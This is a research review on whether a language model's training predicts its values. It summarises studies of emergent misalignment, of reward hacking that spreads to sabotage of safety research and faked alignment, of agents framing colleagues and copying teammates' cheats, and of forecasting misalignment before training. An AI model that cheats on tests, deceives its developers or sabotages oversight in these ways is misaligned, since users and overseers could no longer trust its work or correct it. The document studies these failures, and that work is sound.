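A language model gets its dispositions in stages, each of which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The text contains honest and dishonest characters of every kind, and a pretrained model can continue a passage in the voice of any of them. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of example conversations so that it responds as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers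 or actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score can come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program works.

### How researchers measure a model's values

One way to measure a model's values is to ask it questions on which people disagree. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, and a second model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. The model's value on a topic is the average of these estimates, for instance 60 percent supportive, 30 percent neutral and 10 percent opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

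Most of the other experiments measure misalignment, behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want, such as deception, sabotage or seeking power. Researchers ask the model open-ended questions and have another model score its answers, offer it a choice between two actions, or stage a situation in which it could, for example, frame a colleague.

The results depend heavily on which questions the model is asked. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment started much of this research, found that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions but 6 percent were on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight because the answers were interesting but had fixed the 48 in advance. The scoring also adds noise. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers, agreement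 was only 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Small changes in the instructions can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and 4 of 68 agents (6 percent) broke the rule. The number rose to 30 of 68 (44 percent) when the instructions also mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, even though this didn't permit cheating.

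A model can also do well on the standard questions but give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its earlier training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers made a version of GPT-4o misaligned, then retrained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added a prompt about coding, which resembled the earlier bad training, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still 0.41 percent of the total.

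### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including some about taking over the world. A comparison model trained on secure code did not give such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that it results from training for too long and can be avoided.

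Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They had the models complete 240 sentences that don't call for a harmful ending, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13 percentage points on these sentences and by 23 on a test of deception.

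The effect was much less consistent in the open models. The researchers trained each one with two random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with only one seed, so their outcome depended on chance. The same data therefore had a broad effect on some models and none on others.

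Model size helps predict which models are vulnerable. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the number of parameters (weights) and the effect was 0.67, which gives an R² of 45 percent. Because there were so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval for R² is wide, from about 4 to 80 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned models on medical data instead, the correlation was 0.90.

The amount of training matters too. On average, models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before they became measurably misaligned. Someone who knew the training data but not when training stopped could easily predict the wrong result.

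The subject of the bad examples seems to matter less. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of one model, each fine-tuned on a different subject. On unrelated prompts, 27 percent of answers were misaligned after either the medical or the sports training, and 35 percent after the finance training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum. Answers that users had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. An experiment without a control such as secure code would therefore overstate the effect of bad content.

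Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation they could predict before the narrow training began. They recorded the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a question, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be after fine-tuning. On questions held back from the fit, R² was between 20 and 50 percent. The activations therefore help predict which questions a particular model will answer badly, but this doesn't show that anyone could predict the average behaviour of a model with different training.

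### Learning to exploit rewards

People supplied the bad examples in these experiments, but in reinforcement learning a model can discover bad behaviour by itself, because a program that tricks the automatic tests gets the same reward as one that works. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks that allowed this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' goals. Cheating did not have these wider effects when the training instructions described it as acceptable.

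In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They compared training on 103 exploitable coding problems with training on the same problems with the loopholes closed, and ran each condition five times. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those told that cheating was acceptable scored much like models that had never learned to cheat.

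Jose and Stastny then tested whether training the model beforehand on documents with the same message as the instruction could also prevent the wider misalignment. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. After training on them, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But contrary to the prediction, once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the scores were evenly spaced within those ranges, the documents would account for about two thirds of the variance among the nine runs.

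A second prediction succeeded. Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it cited consequences more often as reasons for its moral judgements, which didn't happen without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove an old one. This explanation fits both results, but they proposed it after the first prediction had failed and tested it on one model.

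The link between cheating and wider misalignment is weaker in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider effects were inconsistent. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model differed only in their random seed, yet one framed a human colleague in 65 percent of tests and the other in 39 percent. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, became significantly less misaligned.

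In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat had almost no wider effect. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of exploitable tasks, without documents about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar tasks, though less than the researchers had expected. On the six tests that MacDiarmid's team had used, the trained models scored close to zero, about the same as untrained ones. They also tried to produce misalignment by telling a model during training that cheating was evil, so that it would learn to disobey, but the model kept cheating and nothing else changed.

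Both models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character, or that varied tasks teach many separate tricks instead of one general attitude. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results. So far, knowing that a model's training rewards cheating helps a lot in predicting that it will cheat on similar tasks, but helps little in predicting the rest of its behaviour.

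### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, from safety research to films about murderous computers. A model might learn from this text how AIs behave, and then behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, which took out over 9 percent of the documents. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents about AIs in dangerous situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

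The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The researchers averaged the results over eight formats that differed in layout and in the order of the options.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
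| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The results went in the predicted direction, except that documents about bad behaviour had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover. Adding documents about good behaviour worked far better than removing text, and the effect survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained with ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with documents about badly behaved AIs was by this point also less misaligned than the one trained with ordinary text.

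Training each model took about 20,000 hours of specialised chip time, so Tice and colleagues trained only one per condition. Averaging over eight formats reduces the influence of wording, but it can't show how much a different random seed would have changed the result. Chance seems unlikely to explain a drop from 45 to 9 percent, but it could more plausibly explain a rise from 45 to 51 percent.

The good documents might also have taught the model to answer this type of question, with little effect on its conduct elsewhere. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests this on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, researchers made three versions, with good documents, bad documents or no documents added, and then trained each to reason. On the original scenarios, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic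 conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both versions behaved at least as well as the one with no added documents. When the models worked as agents, which take actions over many steps, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had more success training models on documents that discuss the principles a model should follow. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed.

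Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training reverses such an effect. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time.

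The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first version then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 percent of the time. Baines and colleagues had not expected so few examples to outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. In conversation, the first version still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

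The documents also did little to teach rules that the examples never demonstrated. Documents about two such rules raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. These figures come from an invented task, and AI companies may use better methods that they haven't published.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that harmful training examples with little or no effect alone can have a strong effect when combined with harmless ones, so the effects of different training data do not simply add up.

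### Values during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly measured models' values during post-training, the training stages after pretraining, to see when those values change. They fine-tuned four models on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca contains artificial instructions and answers. Neither is meant to teach moral or political views.

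Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised neutral answers by 1 point and supportive answers by 15. After seeing these results, the researchers examined the datasets and found that 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Anyone could examine a dataset this way before training and predict the direction of the change.

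The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model picked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage usually changes a model's values very little. Their results on abortion fit that conclusion better than their results on climate change. No type of answer on abortion changed by more than 13 points, while supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods.

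The researchers suspected that the model's values changed little because the two answers in a training pair usually differ in style and seldom in values. They therefore created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, training with DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points and training with SimPO raised it by 15. Training with PPO did not raise it, probably because PPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Predicting a model's values therefore requires knowing the training method as well as the data.

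Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model given the same amount of training without this addition, but many of the tests measure related things and so are not independent. When the researchers trained the traits only in conversations about health, the model also became less deceptive and less prone to cheating in other areas. They say this initially surprised them, although they had earlier seen bad health advice spread misalignment in the same way.

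### Separating the environment from chance

To find out how much of the variation between models comes from their training environments, researchers need several environments and several models from each. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, used this design for language. They had transcripts of recordings from the homes of young children. For each of 16 children, they drew three samples of 100,000 words and trained three small models on each sample with different seeds, 144 models in all. A model's score then has four parts:

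score = overall average + effect of the child's environment + effect of the sample + effect of the seed

If models trained on the same sample differ, the difference comes from the seed. If the averages for a child's three samples differ by more than seeds would explain, the choice of sample matters. Differences between children are evidence for an effect of the environment only if they are larger than both the differences between seeds and the differences between samples.

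The environment clearly affected how well the models predicted speech but hardly affected their grammar scores. All 16 children's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, a measure of how improbable a word is under the model. On a grammar test, the variance between children was only 0.13 times the variance from samples and seeds, so the environment would account for about 12 percent of the total variance. A researcher with one model per child could easily have mistaken chance differences in grammar scores for effects of upbringing.

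Feng and Frank also predicted the performance of models trained on mixtures of children's speech. They compared word frequencies in the training text with those in the text the model had to predict. When they left each training set out of the fit in turn, this comparison explained 93 percent of the variation in performance. That is very accurate, but it concerns how well a model predicts language, not what it values. It is also unsurprising that a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data. There is no equally direct way to compare web text with a model's willingness to frame a colleague.

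By this standard, most experiments on values have too few runs. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so they couldn't estimate the effect of the seed. The two Olmo runs that framed a colleague differed by 26 percentage points, which suggests that the seed's effect can be large.

### Different developers and cheating that spreads

Comparing models from different companies can show whether knowing the developer helps to predict behaviour, but it can't show which difference between the models matters, because their training text, feedback, tasks and size all vary at once. Vaid's experiments measured how often programming agents cheated after they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. The agents included models from OpenAI and Anthropic and two open models. Every OpenAI model cheated more often after seeing this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5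 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

But knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheating far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own models also differed. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1, but from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Training also changes between releases, and Jagadeesh and colleagues report large improvements in beneficial traits between OpenAI's models of April 2025 and April 2026.

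Comparisons between models from different countries are even harder to interpret, because Chinese and American models come from different developers as well as from countries with different laws and languages. Asking one model the same questions in two languages removes the differences in training, but a translated question may not mean quite the same thing.

Vaid's main finding is that behaviour can spread between agents after training. In 17 experiments with predictions registered in advance, 20,111 agents worked on problems with a faulty test, and many could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94 percent cheated when it contained a cheat that had been accepted. If half of a group of these agents saw each kind of record, the record would explain about 81 percent of the variance in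 who cheated, even though every agent had the same weights.

Vaid had predicted that agents would copy cheats because they had been accepted, and agents did copy accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled any work as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating after three rounds from 30 percent of agents to 12 percent.

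The habit of cheating lasted only as long as the agent's context. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

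## What the human evidence implies for AI systems

Someone who has seen how weakly living conditions predict human values might expect broad features of training to predict an AI system's values weakly too. Broad features are facts anyone could list without studying the training data closely, such as the developer, the model's size, the main subjects of its text and whether its tasks reward cheating. The argument has three premises:

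1. Broad conditions predict human values weakly.
2. Training affects a model's values in much the same way as living conditions affect a society's.
3. Whatever makes people's values hard to predict also makes models' values hard to predict.

The premise about people is true of individuals and roughly true of countries. Nine ecological conditions explain perhaps 20 percent of the variation between countries in an average cultural outcome, and about 1 to 2.5 percent of the moral differences among individuals. It isn't clear which figure should apply to a model. Like a person, a model is the product of a single history, so accidents of training don't average out. But researchers can average thousands of a model's answers, as they can with a country's, which removes much of the noise in a single questionnaire. Even if all three premises were true, we couldn't use them to predict the R² for models.

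### Text is more like tradition than climate

Training an AI system is more like cultural transmission, in which people learn values from parents, teachers and religious traditions, than like the influence of ecological conditions. Training text contains many moral opinions, and feedback directly rewards some of them, whereas conditions such as parasites or rice farming can affect values only indirectly.

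AI researcher Quintin Pope writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that other species can pass information to the next generation only through their genes, because death erases whatever each animal has learned. People also inherit what earlier generations taught and wrote. Models learn from the same writing, and often from the output of older models.

Inherited culture is a fairly good predictor of human values. Countries' tightness scores changed little over two decades, for example, and language ancestry accounts for half or more of the variation in some survey values. If learning from text is like inheriting a culture, the human evidence suggests that a model's training could predict its values quite well.

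Upbringing predicts less within a single society, however. Twin studies attribute roughly 40 percent of the variation in political values to genes, and usually find that siblings' shared home makes little difference. These studies don't measure the effect of anything all the families share, such as language and laws. Two developers who train on much the same internet text may be more like two families in one town than two civilisations. If so, knowing which developer trained a model would help predict its values less than the comparison with tradition suggests.

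Reinforcement learning fits the ecological comparison better. A model adapts to a test that accepts bad code, as herders adapt to the risk of theft. In the experiments so far, such tests made models cheat on similar tasks but had inconsistent effects on the rest of their behaviour. People's response to COVID-19 was similarly narrow, as they became stricter about hand washing but not in general.

### What developers can know that historians can't

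Developers can repeat training with one change, so they can find out what causes a model's values much more easily than historians can find out what causes a society's. This is less helpful for predicting the values of the largest models, which are too expensive to train repeatedly and may not respond to changes as smaller ones do.

Developers also have far better records of training. A historian of disease might have one rating per country, based on old medical maps, while a developer can keep every document, example and reward. A detailed analysis of this material might predict a lot, even if broad descriptions of it predict little.

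Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, found a case of this. They trained models on examples that seemed unrelated to the preferences the models later acquired, such as those for pandas and Ronald Reagan. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o's assessments of the examples predicted the changes. The researchers then recorded the original model's activations as it read the examples, and added their average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, named each item.

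| Item | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four items but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference nearly disappeared. Training on neutral data had much the same effect on New York, so the hidden bias probably wasn't responsible. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, so the predictions weren't fixed in advance. The results still show that a dataset can contain information about a model's future preferences that a reader would miss.

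How well training predicts a model also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during pretraining. Three simple measures, including how common a word is and how closely its meaning fits the context, explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' word predictions. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) forecasts which passages a model will memorise from new training data, using only measurements of the model taken before that training. Both results count against the idea that neural networks are unpredictable in general, though neither concerns a model's values.

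### Shared biology and the dispute over upbringing

People everywhere have similar brains, which probably limits how much their values can differ. Ethnographic records suggest we can safely guess that an unfamiliar society praises family loyalty, but there may be no equally safe guess about what an unfamiliar AI model values.

R² is the proportion of variance explained, so it doesn't show how large the remaining errors are. If societies' scores on some value have a standard deviation of 1, an R² of 20 percent leaves a typical error of about 0.9. If AI models' scores varied three times as much, the same R² would leave a typical error of about 2.7.

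Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, thinks human upbringing is a poor guide to AI because it relies on evolved biology. His 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* compares a child to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. Cold triggers this growth only because the animal has genes for growing fur, sensing cold and connecting the two. Similarly, kind parenting affects children because evolution prepared them to respond to kindness. An AI without that machinery might not respond to the same treatment.

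If this is right, it also undermines the inference that conditions will predict moral variation only weakly in models because they do so in people. People may respond to disease by becoming warier of strangers because their ancestors evolved to do so. A model has no such evolved response, so the strength of the human response doesn't indicate how strongly text or rewards will affect the model.

In a conversation published in 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky why most children who are punished for stealing learn not to steal, when they could learn only not to get caught. Yudkowsky answered that people are born with a set of parts from which moral feelings can develop. As evidence, he cited the failure of Soviet education to produce selfless citizens and the finding that people solve some logic puzzles better when the task is to catch a cheat.

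Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will be caught, so "never steal" works better for them than "steal when it's safe", and the habit lasts. If so, general learning could produce honesty without a special mechanism for it. Researchers could test this on models by catching every early attempt to cheat in one training run and only some attempts in another, then giving both models a chance to cheat unseen.

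The Soviet example is weak evidence, because it had no comparison group and a government can fail to make people selfless while still changing many of their other values. It could also support the opposite conclusion about AI. If human nature limited the effect of Soviet schooling, training might have a larger effect on a model without human nature, and would then be a better predictor of its values.

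The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing with Pope in 2022, viewed the human evidence much more favourably. People are the only known general intelligences, and many care about others, including animals and children, who have far less power. Turner and Pope argued that researchers should work out how people come to care during their lifetimes, which doesn't require repeating evolution, just as building an aeroplane didn't require evolving birds.

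Part of the disagreement is about what the genome's small size implies. Yudkowsky estimates that only about 7.5 megabytes of the genome describe how to wire the brain. Turner and Pope infer that people must learn most of their values, starting from fairly simple inborn rewards. Yudkowsky agrees that adults have learned far more than their genes contain, but he thinks those few megabytes strongly affect what a child learns from experience, and that training a large neural network won't reproduce what they encode.

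The weak link between ecology and values is no objection to Turner and Pope's proposal, because figures for variance explained concern only differences between people. Suppose that every child learns empathy from being cared for, and that nearly every child gets enough care. Care would then explain almost none of the variation in empathy, although nobody would develop empathy without it.

Their proposal requires someone to identify the process and reproduce it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the researcher Steven Byrnes starts from people's inborn social and moral drives, but he describes what code would produce good motivations as an unsolved question. People's behaviour also depends on other people. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that the social norms and institutions that restrain humans still do not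 constrain AI systems. An AI system that reproduced the human learning process might therefore behave worse without neighbours, employers and courts to restrain it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these views in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He points out that pretraining on human text gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to instil those values. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. This is a good reply to the fur analogy, since a pretrained model does have some machinery for responding to moral language, even if that machinery came from text instead of genes.

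Carlsmith still expects models' motives to be strange in important ways, which would make their behaviour in new situations harder to predict. But he thinks a model can be safe without human-like values if it reliably refuses to seize power or resist correction in the situations it actually meets. He adds that people who treat strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many unfamiliar situations in which models behave well.

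Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as holding that how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. Few observers of early humans would have predicted that people would like artificial sweetener or sex with contraception. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The same objection applies to using figures from anthropology to predict AI. Experiments on models are better evidence about current systems, though researchers can't run them on systems far more capable than any that exist.

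Training could predict a model's behaviour well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, starts from the observation that models with very different motives could all do well in reinforcement learning. For example, a model motivated by high scores and one motivated to help might act identically until the two aims conflict.

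### Related models and rare failures

Like countries, AI models are not independent of one another. Developers build new models from old ones, train them on the same websites and train some models on other models' answers. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs these relationships with a method from genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's answer as a variant of that gene, then measures how similar two models' variants are. For five models with a known history, it recovered the correct family tree.

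Relatedness matters for safety because similar models may fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that differences between models' outputs help predict which models will fail on the same things. Related models, like related countries, also provide less independent evidence than unrelated ones. If a formula seems to predict a new model's values from its training, that may be only because the new model is closely related to one used to fit the formula.

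Accurate predictions of average behaviour can also miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its users in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss this about 90 percent of the time, and the model's average score would hardly change. If the model had a million conversations a day, it would attempt sabotage in about 100 of them. This problem matters less in most research on human values, because one unusually cruel person has limited power, while a single model can run as millions of copies.

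### Forecasting values before training

The best way to test the inference is to predict models' values before training them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Forecasters estimated the probability that a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common in a given model. Chen and colleagues fitted their own forecasting formula to weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable ones with datasets they had not used to fit it.

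The formula relies mainly on an AI system that reads part of the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. Another model then scores how strongly the data encourage each failure. The most useful predictor was the highest of these scores, whichever failure it was for, because data that encouraged one kind of bad behaviour tended to encourage several.

Given one case where a failure appeared and one where it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability of failure 80 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Leading AI models that made forecasts after just reading 100 training examples scored between 48 and 65 percent.

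Their results also allow a rough comparison with the human figures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the failure appeared and 0 if it didn't. Failures appeared in 22 percent of the test cases, so forecasting 22 percent every time would score 0.173. The formula scored 0.134, which is 23 percent lower. This is equivalent to an R² of 23 percent on new cases, slightly above the 20 percent for ecological conditions and countries. The 20 percent figure, however, did not come from a test on new countries.

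The figure is uncertain, because the 426 test forecasts cover only five models and perhaps as few as six datasets. Each training run also used only 1,000 examples, and the failures were answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used their method to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, models did better on those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

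Among the weaker models, the kind of failure accounted for 8 percent of the variation in which failures appeared, the dataset for 33 percent and the model for 19 percent. The other 40 percent came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from chance. A forecaster who knew the average effect of every dataset and every model would therefore still make many mistakes.

A fuller test of the inference would cover pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, and would work as follows:

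1. Before training, forecasters record the broad features of each training run, detailed measurements of its data, and the values of any parent model.
2. They publish a forecast for each outcome, including how large the change will be, and can't revise it later.
3. Developers train several models in each environment with different random seeds.
4. Researchers fit formulas on some families of models and score them on others, leaving out whole developers and training methods.
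5. They compare the results with simple guesses, such as the average model's score or the parent's score.

The repeated runs show how much of the variance comes from random seeds, which limits the R² any forecast could reach. Comparing the broad features with the detailed measurements tests the inference most directly. If broad features predicted almost nothing about a new family of models while detailed measurements predicted a lot, the human analogy would be right about broad features but would not justify giving up on prediction.

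The forecasts should include situations where theories of AI motivation make different predictions. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several possible results of training, including a model that pursues high scores for their own sake and one that pursues things that were merely correlated with high scores in training. Researchers could offer a trained model a way to raise its score that defeats the purpose of the task. The two theories predict different choices, and forecasters could commit to one of these predictions before training begins.

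Forecasts of rare failures need a separate score. If one model in 100 develops a dangerous value, a forecaster who always predicts that no model will is right 99 percent of the time but misses the one that does. A better measure is the share of dangerous models that forecasters flagged, together with the number of false alarms.

Tests on familiar models can also lead researchers to choose a forecasting method that works less well on new ones. Chen and colleagues compared a simple formula with more flexible ones. On new datasets but familiar models, the best flexible formula ranked cases correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the simple one. On the stronger models they had held back, the flexible formulas scored 74 to 77 percent and the simple one 79 percent.
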